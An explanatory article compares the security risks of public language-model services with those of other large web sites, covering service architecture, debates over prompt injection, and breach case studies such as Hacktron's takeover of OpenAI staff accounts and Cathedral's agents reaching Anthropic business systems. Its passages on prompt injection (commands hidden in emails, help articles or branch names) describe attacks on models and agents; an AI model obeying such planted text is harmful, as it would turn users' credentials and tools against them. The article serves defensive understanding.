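# Security risks of running a large public language-model service, compared with running any large web site

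## How a public language-model service works, and what it shares with any large web site

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. Its predictions depend on the model weights, billions of numbers set during a long and expensive training run. A public language-model service puts a model behind a web site so that anyone with a browser can ask it questions. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company that runs the service, called the provider, usually also sells access to programmers, whose own software can send text to the model. They pay for the text the model reads and writes.

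The biggest public language-model services now rank with the largest sites on the web. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Two months earlier, CTV News had reported that OpenAI had passed one billion active users and served more than two million businesses. These services also handle traffic from other software, which providers meter in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute of this traffic.

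A site of that size attracts thieves, fraudsters and vandals whatever it sells. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model system as a set of software parts that includes a model, a user interface, databases, and modules that process inputs and outputs. The paper argues that such a system inherits the usual threats to software and adds some of its own. How much it adds is harder to say, and depends on which parts a shop's or newspaper's site also has and which are there only because of the model.

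### A chat message, from browser to answer

OpenAI has published little about how chatgpt.com is built, so parts of this description rely on outside observation. performance.dev's *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (2026) describes the site's page source, scripts and network traffic. A visitor's browser first connects to Cloudflare's content-delivery network, a group of computers in many cities that accept connections from nearby visitors and send them stored copies of a site's fixed files. Two checks run in the background while the page loads. Cloudflare gives the browser a small computing puzzle, which takes very little computation for one visitor but adds up for someone running a million scripts. An OpenAI program called Sentinel collects details about the browser that help distinguish people from bots.

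Many sites would require a login at this point, but ChatGPT does not. It gives each anonymous visitor an identifier so that the rate limiter can count that visitor's requests and refuse any above the limit. Claude's site does require a login, and performance.dev points out that this leaves Anthropic with less abuse to deal with, while every abusive anonymous request costs OpenAI money. The login system itself can come from another company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names Okta's Auth0 service as the supplier of user authentication for the API and the business versions of ChatGPT.

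Requests that pass these checks reach the application server, the program that looks up the user's account, loads old conversations and saves new ones. It uses a database and a cache, a fast store of recently used records that handles most of the reads. Zhang (2026), in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, describes an arrangement that engineers at any big site would recognise. One main copy of PostgreSQL, a long-established database program, handles the writes, and nearly 50 other copies handle most of the reads that reach the database. OpenAI has moved some of the heaviest writing to other systems.

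This part of the service can also fail in the same ways as other large web sites. If the cache fails, the database suddenly has to handle the reads the cache would have served. Requests time out, the software retries them, and the retries add to the load, which can slow both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI limits request rates at four layers to prevent this. The one top-severity PostgreSQL incident in the year before Zhang wrote came from a surge in users, as could happen at a ticket seller. A new image generator brought in more than 100 million sign-ups within a week, and write traffic rose more than tenfold.

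After these steps, the application server assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this answer: the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the new message and any document that the user attached or the service fetched. Safety filters, often models themselves, check for forbidden content. A provider can run them on the message before the main model receives it, on the answer as it is generated, or on the stored conversation afterwards. When its models flag something, OpenAI may send samples to outside reviewers at firms such as TaskUs and Accenture. Social networks screen users' posts in much the same way, but they seldom have to screen text that their own systems have just generated.

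The model server then produces the answer, and the service sends it to the browser piece by piece over a connection that stays open. This is a standard web technique that ChatGPT has used since 2022.

### How the model produces the answer

Inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, happens in two steps. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, explain both from the perspective of Cloudflare, which also runs other companies' models for its customers. In the first step, prefill, the model processes the whole context. All the tokens are already available, so the chip can work on many of them at once, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast this step runs. In the second step, decode, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and uses the lengthened text to produce the next. The limit here is usually how fast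 the chip can fetch numbers from memory.

The key-value cache links the two steps. For each token in the context, the model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value. To compute a later token, it uses the keys of earlier tokens to determine which of them matter, and mixes in their values accordingly. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server keeps them in memory rather than recomputing them for the entire conversation at every new token. This cache is very different from the one in front of the database. It holds data computed from a customer's private text, and it sits mainly in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips that do the arithmetic.

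Unrelated customers share a machine because of how these chips work. In *Scaling ChatGPT*, Evan Morikawa, who led the engineering team behind ChatGPT when it launched, explains the reasons. At each step of writing a response, the chip has to move an amount of data roughly equal to all the model's weights from memory into its circuits. An H100, one of the Nvidia chips OpenAI was using in about early 2024, could do 591 arithmetic operations in the time it took to move one byte. A machine serving one customer would therefore spend most of its time waiting for memory. If it handles many customers' requests in a batch, each pass through the weights serves all of them. A provider that gave every customer a private machine would be paying for many idle chips.

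The key-value caches of these customers lie in the same GPU memory. When it fills up, the server discards the caches of conversations that have been idle for too long, and recomputes them if the customers return. Later systems share caches more widely. Cloudflare's can pass a cache between machines in a cluster, and can move it to disk so that it lasts longer. Chen and colleagues also asked their heaviest internal users to mark each request with its session, so that it would go where the earlier text had already been processed. The share of input tokens found in cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times. Such savings reduce the number of GPUs a provider needs, so it has a strong motive to share and reuse caches, and measures that further separate customers are likely to raise its costs.

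### Requests from programs and from agents

A program bypasses the web page and sends its request with an API key, a secret string that gives it access to the service and identifies the account to charge. According to Trackr.Live, an unsigned engineering blog, a content-delivery network takes the connection, and then a gateway checks the key, decides whether the account may spend more money this minute, picks the version of the model and looks for text it has already processed. The gateway then queues the request for the model or returns an error. Engineering Enablement's *ChatGPT System Design*, a newsletter, adds that this gateway resembles that of any large system but protects GPUs, a scarcer resource.

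Both are outsiders' accounts and deserve some caution, though OpenAI's own documents are consistent with them where they overlap. The supplier list shows Cloudflare serving both the API and business ChatGPT, and Zhang writes that the API and ChatGPT rely on the same database system. Payment firms and map services also issue API keys, and as with a language-model service, anyone who holds a key can use the account. The difference is that one request to a model may contain ten words and another a long book, whereas requests for a map are all much alike.

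An agent is a model that acts through tools, and a connector is a link that gives a model access to a user's account on another service, such as mail or a calendar. Suppose someone asks an agent to find an invoice in their mail and draft a reply. They have already signed in to the mail service and approved the link, so the provider has a credential for the mailbox. The context now includes descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the call with the user's credential and adds the retrieved mail to the context as text. The model then reads the updated context and writes either another call or the answer.

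Agents produce long inputs partly because every round sends the whole conversation again. vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models, reports that agents are becoming a major source of its traffic.

Web sites were connecting to their users' other accounts before language models did. Budgeting sites, for example, read users' bank statements, but a programmer decided beforehand what the site would do with them. With an agent, the model chooses the next action, and it may have just read an email that anyone could have sent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, think this changes the security problem. A model that can only write may produce harmful text, but if the same model has access to files, mail or a terminal, its failure can have effects outside the conversation.

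Set against a large site with no model, the parts compare as follows.

| Part | Which requests use it | Does a site without a model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content-delivery network | All | Yes |
| Browser checks | Chat in a browser | Yes |
| Login or API key | Most chats; all programs | Yes |
| Rate limiter | All | Yes, though it seldom has to count tokens |
| Application server, database and its cache | All | Yes |
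| Safety filters | All, to varying degrees | Yes for users' posts, rarely for the site's own output |
| Assembly of the context | All | No |
| Model server and key-value cache | All | No |
| Stored credential for another service | Agents with connectors | Yes, on many sites |
| Tool calls that a model writes | Agents | No |

### What people hand over

Besides the kind of customer records a shop keeps, a chat service stores what people wrote when they wanted help. Useful help depends on details, so users may share a blood test, an employment contract, company code that will not run or a letter to an estranged brother. Some of this information concerns people who have never used the service. Connectors can add anything in a linked mailbox or folder. Mail companies hold equally intimate material, but a chat provider may have the mail, the user's questions about it and the model's answers in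 one place.

The material also passes to other companies. OpenAI lists six suppliers of cloud infrastructure, including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. It lists another supplier, Merge, that handles data only when a business customer turns on connectors. Anthropic also uses several cloud companies. It stores customers' data in the United States, but by default it may also send their traffic to selected countries in Europe, Asia and Australia. According to ConductAtlas, an outside record of such supplier lists, Anthropic uses other firms for billing, fraud detection, identity checks and web search.

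### The ordinary risks of a large site

Security engineers had names for most of a provider's troubles long before there were chatbots.

- Denial of service means making a service unavailable by exhausting its capacity, typically with a flood of junk traffic from many machines.
- Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation settles what that user may see or do. A thief with a stolen password defeats the first. A site that shows one customer another's invoices has failed at the second.
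- In an injection attack, someone submits data that the receiving program runs as part of a command, for example a command to its database.
- Cross-site scripting plants an attacker's code in a page that other people open. The code runs in their browsers as if it came from the site, and can take over their logged-in sessions.
- Fake accounts and fraud go together: criminals register in bulk, often with stolen cards or invented identities, to collect free trials, send spam or get round a ban.
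- Supplier compromise is a break-in by way of a company or a piece of software on which the site relies. For a provider, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, that can include a doctored model file.
- Insider theft is the copying of data or secrets by an employee or contractor who has legitimate access to them. At a provider, that access may extend to customers' prompts and to the models themselves.

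*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) took ten risks that OWASP, a community project for software security, had published for language-model applications, and looked for counterparts in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. Every risk except misinformation had at least one counterpart.

The match is looser than that count suggests. Prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend, shares entries with cross-site scripting and database injection, but it also has its own entry, which describes a weakness of language models. Leaks of a provider's hidden instructions fall under the broad heading of exposed sensitive information. An engineer can learn from either entry which family the flaw belongs to, but must still find out whether that family's usual defences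 work on a model.

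## Three views of what is new

Security specialists broadly agree that a public model service has all the ordinary problems of a large site, but they disagree about how much of its risk those problems account for. Some expect most of the trouble to come from unpatched software, open databases and other familiar lapses. Others think models have a flaw that web security cannot fix. A third group thinks the old risks return in forms that cost more or reach further. Few people hold only one of these views, and one paper from Microsoft contains support for all three.

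### A model service is software, and fails like software

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took the position in August 2023 that an AI system is simply a kind of software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring complained that discussions of AI were full of mysticism. They argued that AI makers should record known flaws under public identifiers, keep a list of the components they use, and make sure that opening a model file cannot run an attacker's code, as other software makers should already be doing. They thought that AI engineers had put off too much of this work.

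Lai and Spring conclude that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Their best argument is that an attacker who wants to change a model's output has another option besides studying the model until they find an input that fools it. The attacker could use existing methods to get into the server through a known flaw in the surrounding software, and change the output from there.

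The cloud-security company Wiz drew a similar lesson in January 2025, after its researchers found a DeepSeek database of chat logs open to anyone on the internet. Wiz wrote that much of the attention goes to futuristic threats, but "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Wiz sells protection against such lapses, and its researchers were examining DeepSeek's internet-facing machines, so they were likely to find this kind of problem, but it took them only minutes.

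Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, provides a clearer example. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing product that used generative AI and relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a free program that many sites use to convert video. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that made the server send requests to machines inside the company's network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The developers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment with no access to the network. Neither the attack nor the repair involved the model, and any site that accepts users' videos could have had the same flaw. In CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, Ram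 Shankar Siva Kumar of the red team cited an outdated video library to argue that familiar security practices still matter.

Lai and Spring do accept that an input designed to fool a model differs in practice from ordinary bad input, even if the idea is similar. Their examples were cars that misbehave on the road and objects hidden from security cameras, not chatbots with access to someone's mail. They also note that attackers can sometimes recover training data by questioning a model, so they write that a sensible policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. A public chat service cannot follow that advice, since its business is to let strangers question the model. On this point at least, their reasoning seems to set such a service apart from most software.

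### Models have a flaw that web security cannot close

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. A few days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and database injection but had no idea how to beat this attack reliably. Anyone who could write a sentence could attempt it. A defence that worked on one model might fail on the next version, so developers would have to retest their defences with every upgrade.

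Willison is especially critical of partial fixes. A programmer can stop database injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Willison (2025) points out that this protection is complete. A filter that catches 99% of prompt injections is much weaker, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is about 99%.

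The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares the problem to a flaw in the telephone network of the 1960s. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), he recalls that AT&T's network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could whistle a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this type of fraud ended only when engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier sees no such fix for today's models, which are useful precisely because the text they read changes what they do, but he expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate commands from data.

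Schneier's later statements are stronger, though not entirely consistent. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he wrote that no existing agent system was secure against these attacks. In January 2026, he and Barath Raghavan published *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* on Schneier on Security. They called prompt injection unsolvable and said that it gets worse when models have tools, but they also conceded that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The concession is easier to defend, because years of failed fixes show that the problem is hard but cannot show that it has no solution.

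*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns web specialists against comparing prompt injection with database injection, because the comparison leads them to expect an equally complete fix. Such a fix may never come, since current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that with a model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit what it achieves. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

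A short list of past incidents would not reassure David C much. Researchers described database injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when many sites depended on databases and few owners had dealt with the risk. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and a similar wave of breaches could follow.

Results from 2026 are much better than the early warnings suggested. In June Willison reported on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to get an AI assistant to reveal a secret, and all of the attempts failed. In August he discussed a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models working as coding agents with an automatic check on their actions. Willison accepts that the labs' training has made these attacks much harder.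 He still wants more independent confirmation, and he advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

His caution seems right. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, while a real attacker can invent new ones. Many attacks could succeed against a service with hundreds of millions of users even at a rate too low for a test of that size to detect.

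### Old risks return with different costs and reach

Singh and colleagues take a middle position. They matched each of OWASP's ten language-model risks to the closest ordinary web threat by asking how the attacker gets in, how the system handles the attacker's input, which protective boundary fails, and what harm results. They then reviewed 105 studies to see how models alter those threats. They conclude that models amplify the old risks rather than replace them, and that existing defences are necessary but insufficient.

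Three of their ten rows show how much the closeness of the match varies.

| Model risk | Closest ordinary threat | Entries in the catalogue of software flaws | What a model changes, according to Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Injected instructions and confused deputies | Cross-site scripting; database, code and command injection; an entry written for model prompts | Plain sentences in a web page or email can act as commands |
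| Unbounded consumption | Exhaustion of computing resources | Uncontrolled resource use; excessive repetition | One request can trigger a disproportionate amount of computing |
| Misinformation | Manipulated content and social engineering | None | A model can produce believable falsehoods in bulk |

The attacks in the consumption row usually need a great deal of traffic against an ordinary site, but a few long prompts can keep a language model's expensive chips busy. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers made responses up to 280 times slower. The attacks in the prompt injection row are open to more people because they no longer require writing code. Models can also bring back old flaws. Singh and colleagues list CVE-2024-7764, a vulnerability that let attackers carry out ordinary database injection through database commands that a model had written.

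Misinformation has no entry in the catalogue because it can occur without a mistake in anyone's code. Singh and colleagues pair it with social engineering, the manipulation of people. They imagine an attacker planting false text in the help articles that a customer-support assistant reads, so that the assistant warns users about a security problem and sends them to a fake login page. The comparison works well for this attack but less well when a model makes up a fact with no attacker involved, since that is a serious product defect though hardly a security breach.

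The mapping is useful, but it is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because almost any risk has a closest counterpart. Two of the paper's ten "traditional" categories are named after parts of model systems. They cover leaks of system prompts (the provider's hidden instructions) and of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The introduction places four risks outside conventional web security, yet the table matches three of them to existing software flaws. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might choose different matches, and that a single author classified the 105 studies. They worked from OWASP's 2025 list, which OWASP (2026) has since replaced. For most rows, their table gives no measure of how much worse the risk has become.

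### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about which stage of an attack people mean. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, modelled attacks on a hospital's AI assistant as sequences of steps. In a simple example, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, either by posing as a user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects a prompt that draws out patients' records. Stronger authentication makes the first step harder, and prompt filters make the second harder. The modelled attacks often passed through the same few points, where a single defence could obstruct several of them. The paper analysed a design rather than real break-ins, but it shows why separate lists of "AI attacks" and "ordinary attacks" can mislead, since one attack can combine both kinds of step.

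Schneier himself has moved in this direction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as only the first of seven stages. In the later stages, the attacker gains more privileges, explores the system, stays in it, controls it remotely, spreads to other systems and finally does the intended harm. Network defenders have been interrupting most of those later stages for years. Someone can therefore believe that prompt injection has no complete cure and still expect ordinary security work to prevent much of the damage.

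That leaves several real disagreements:

- **What past incidents can tell us.** If most breaches so far have been ordinary ones, that supports Lai and Spring's order of priorities. David C's history of database injection suggests that it may also be too early to count.
- **Whether partial protection is enough.** Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to go the way of the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and the excess runs as commands. Layered defences and safer design have largely contained that attack without eliminating it. David C thinks the comparison fails, because computers can enforce a separation between data and instructions in memory and a model has no such separation to enforce. In practice the two sides give similar advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tell developers to assume that a model given untrusted input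 may produce any output at all.
- **When a higher cost makes a different risk.** To a network engineer, a flood of expensive prompts may be one more case for a rate limiter. To Singh and colleagues it calls for controls that track the cost of each request.
- **What a provider should fix first.** Lai and Spring would begin with the conventional software. Schneier would think hard before releasing an agent at all, and no amount of patching would change his mind.

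### Three questions for each risk

Arguments about whether a risk is new often go unresolved because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the risk. Database injection and prompt injection both let an attacker's text act as a command, but only prompt injection lets that text take over a language model. The most useful description gives an engineer the detail needed to choose a remedy. At that level of detail, three questions can settle most cases.

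One view is that a risk is new only if the failure could not happen on a site with no model. The fair comparison is with the large site most like the service in the relevant respect, because almost every risk would look new next to a newspaper's site. For private messages, the comparison is with an email provider, and for customers who share machines, it is with a cloud provider.

**Does the standard remedy still work?** It may work unchanged, work after some adaptation, or have no effective equivalent. A remedy counts as working even if it costs more.

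**Does the cost or damage per attack change much?** Here "much" means enough to change how a sensible provider would defend itself. A tenfold increase would normally qualify, but a 10% increase would not. Only the provider's losses count, including harm to its users for which it will be held responsible.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts.

| Possible without a model? | Standard remedy | Large change in cost or damage? | Verdict |
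|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Works as it stands | No | Carries over unchanged |
| Yes | Works as it stands | Yes | Carries over with changed terms |
| Yes | Works after adaptation | Yes or no | Carries over with changed terms |
| Yes | Has no effective equivalent | Yes or no | New |
| No | Does not arise | Does not arise | New |

The fourth row is the most open to dispute. Singh and colleagues might object that a risk with a known earlier form is not new, even if the old remedy no longer works. But a provider facing such a risk cannot copy what other sites do, so in practice it has an unfamiliar problem. Prompt injection is the obvious candidate for this row, but its classification depends on whether anything can protect a model from injection the way parameterised queries protect a database.

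The security hole in Microsoft's video product is easy to classify as a risk that carries over unchanged. Any video site could have the same hole, an update and isolation closed it, and the model made little difference to the damage. The risk from a flood of very long prompts would carry over with changed terms if a limit on the number of requests failed to stop the flood but a limit on tokens did, because the old remedy would work once adapted.

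How new a risk is does not determine how serious it is. An unsecured database is one of the oldest failures on the web, and it can still expose every conversation a company has stored.

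## Are these companies breached in the same ways as other web companies?

Model providers are mostly breached in the same ways as other web companies. Most known leaks and break-ins at these providers began with a software bug, a missing access check, an open database or a supplier with weak security. Engineers fixed these problems much as they would have at a shop or a bank. The main difference so far is how much an intruder can reach after taking over one account.

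### Bugs and missing locks

ChatGPT's first big leak, in March 2023, came from the cache in front of its database. According to OpenAI, its servers kept a pool of open connections to Redis, a program that holds data in memory, and reused each connection for successive requests. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection, perhaps for a different user, could then receive it.

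The leftover data usually caused an error, and the user had to try again. But if the data was of the expected type, the server accepted another person's record as the user's own. The fault began to show at 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, when OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some people saw the titles of another user's conversations, and may have seen the first message of a new one. During a nine-hour window, the subscription page and some confirmation emails could also reveal a subscriber's card type and the last four digits of the card number. The page could also show the person's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date.

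OpenAI estimated that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during the window. It believed far fewer people's data had actually reached a stranger, since someone had to open that page or a misdirected email at the wrong moment. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the Redis maintainers a fix, and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Any busy site that used the same library in the same way could have had this leak, and the repair did not involve the model.

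In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that accepted commands from anyone who connected, without a password, so an attacker would not have needed to exploit a bug. The database ran on ClickHouse, a program for searching large volumes of records. Wiz counted more than a million log entries, which included chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

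Engineers at all kinds of web companies log requests to trace faults. An online shop's log mostly records which pages people opened, while a chat service's log may contain everything they wrote. That made the DeepSeek leak worse than the same mistake at a shop, but an email provider that logged its customers' messages would have exposed just as much. A password and a closed port would have prevented either leak, so this is also the same risk that other web companies face.

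Meta's chatbot had an equally familiar flaw. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, had been able to read other people's prompts and the answers to them. When a user edited a prompt, Meta's servers gave it a number. Hodkasia changed the number in his browser's traffic, and the servers returned somebody else's prompt without checking whether he was allowed to see it. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected prompts in bulk. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025, paid Hodkasia $10,000 and found no evidence of abuse. Web developers have made the same mistake with invoices and medical records for decades, and the fix is still to have the server check who owns a record before returning it.

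A smaller lapse occurred on users' computers. Fortune (2024) reported that the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito had found ChatGPT's Mac app storing conversations as unencrypted text. OpenAI changed the app to encrypt them. The developers of any program that stores private messages on a computer also have to decide whether to encrypt them.

### Break-ins by way of suppliers

A company can secure its own machines and still lose data that it has given to someone else. Until November 2025, OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to measure how people used the web site for its API. An attacker broke into Mixpanel that month and copied a file about OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's notice, the file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details.

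OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began a wider review of its suppliers and warned customers about phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender. The warning was sensible, because a thief who knows that someone has an API account, and knows its identifier, can write a believable email asking for the API key. This kind of supplier breach poses the same risk to other web companies, and a bank or an airline that used Mixpanel would have responded in the same way. The damage depended on how much data OpenAI had chosen to send to Mixpanel.

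Attackers can also get in through software packages. Web programmers usually download some of their code as packages from public collections such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package can run code on the machine that installs it, so an attacker who slips malicious code into a popular package can run it inside the companies whose programmers install that package.

OpenAI was breached through a compromised open-source package in May 2026. A group called TeamPCP had compromised 84 versions of a package from TanStack, a common open-source library. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reported that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone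 had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or changed its software.

OpenAI ended login sessions and replaced the credentials. It also replaced the certificates that let a Mac verify that an app comes from OpenAI, and told Mac users to update by June 12. With a stolen certificate, a criminal could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. Any company that distributes Mac software would have had to consider the same precaution. TanStack's library is for building web applications in general, so any web company that uses it faces the same risk. Model providers also rely on specialised software for running models, and flaws in that software can affect the separation between customers.

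### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

We can learn the most about assistant accounts from a break-in on July 25, 2026. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one of them to propose a change to the company's internal code. The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, published the details that September in *Hacking OpenAI* under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026).

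The researchers began with community.openai.com, OpenAI's public help forum. The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and the company that makes Discourse hosts it. Visitors could sign in with their OpenAI accounts, so the researchers suspected that controlling the forum would give them a path to those accounts. They already knew that Discourse itself was hard to attack. On July 23 they started looking at the other software it used to process uploaded images.

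Discourse normally checks images with a tool called FastImage. FastImage cannot read HEIF, a format iPhones use, so Discourse passed HEIF files to a second program, ImageMagick, which decoded them with a library called libheif. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to inspect libheif. The model found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. Libheif's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without describing the change as a security fix, and the forum's version of the Debian operating system had never received it.

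The flaw was a buffer overflow. The researchers exploited it with a specially made image to run their own commands on the forum's server, where they soon gained administrator privileges. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reported that they used a newer Claude model, Opus 5, to combine this flaw with a second one.

The second flaw was a misconfiguration in "Sign in with OpenAI", OpenAI's own login system. It let someone who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in to it. Those accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary users were exposed too, but employees' accounts were more useful to an attacker because some employees had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps internal code.

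To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review) in OpenAI's main internal repository. This showed that an outsider could submit code to the repository, but not that the code could pass review and get into a product.

The researchers went from initial discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours. They reported the problem to OpenAI on the morning of July 25, before they demonstrated access to employees' accounts, and stopped testing that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later and began processing images in an isolated environment to limit the harm from any future decoder fault.

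OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward but clarified that it was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse". Its reward programme explicitly excluded the forum, with good reason, because another company, Discourse, hosted it. But an intruder has no reason to respect that exclusion, and the forum had a trusted connection to OpenAI's login system.

Most of the chain looks familiar when one asks how to repair each part.

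| Weakness | Remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An image decoder without an available fix | Install the fixed version | Carries over unchanged |
| A forum that decodes strangers' images without isolation | Run the decoder in an isolated environment | Carries over unchanged |
| A login system that lets control of the forum lead to ChatGPT accounts | Correct the login configuration | Carries over unchanged |
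| An assistant account that opens an employee's other services | Limit what the assistant may reach, and for how long | Carries over with changed terms |

Rod Trent, a technology blogger, thinks the AI's role in the OpenAI break-in gets too much attention. In *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (2026), he calls the case the kind of supply-chain and identity failure that a competent security team should have expected. (OpSec, or operational security, means a company's everyday protective habits.) He notes that a model helped write the attack code, but people chose the target and found the way through the login system. CBS News, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, took the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable the leading AI companies are. Trent better explains how the intruders got in, but he doesn't explain how much they could have reached afterwards.

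A stolen shopping account gives a thief an address, a list of orders and perhaps the use of a saved card. The accounts that Hacktron took over gave access to GitHub and potentially to Slack, email and anything else their owners had connected. The closest comparison is a Google account, which also gives access to a person's mail, files and logins at other sites. An assistant account can make the same range of services available through one text box, with an agent that will search them and act in them on request.

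The standard way to limit the damage from a stolen account is to give each account only the access it needs and require a fresh login before anything risky. This still works, but it needs adapting for agents, which are useful partly because they can keep working while their owners are away. A login request every few minutes would prevent that. A provider can instead make connections read-only by default, let them expire, and ask for approval before the agent changes anything important. A stolen account can now do enough damage to justify that effort. Providers therefore share this risk with other web companies, but the possible damage is greater and the remedy has to be adapted.

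Two other flaws suggest that the problem extends beyond one forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that a flaw in Codex had exposed the credentials that Codex used to act on GitHub. An attacker who could edit a shared project could compromise several of its users by hiding commands in the name of a branch, a separate line of work within the project. OpenAI fixed the flaw. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* (Pedhapati and sudi) describes a bug in OpenAI's browser, which has a built-in agent. The bug let the researchers control tabs, watch browsing in real time and capture login credentials for any site. OpenAI has since made Hacktron a partner in finding weaknesses in its systems.

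Providers are also exposed through their own staff's use of the product. An OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account could lead to the company's code, whereas a shop employee's customer account holds their shopping. Google has long had a similar problem because its employees work in its own mail and documents services. A company can reduce the risk by separating staff accounts from the public login system and limiting which outside sites may accept those accounts.

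### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Cathedral, a security startup founded earlier in 2026 by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke into Anthropic by a more ordinary route. The break-in became public on October 26, 2026, and the two companies disagree about its importance. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Nobody has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws.

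According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of business systems, but denied that it had reached customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights.

Anthropic told the Washington Post that, before the successful attack, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique concluded in *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* that the figure of under 12 hours covered only the successful phase. If Anthropic's account is right, the failed attempt suggests that its own software was harder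 to break into than the software it had bought.

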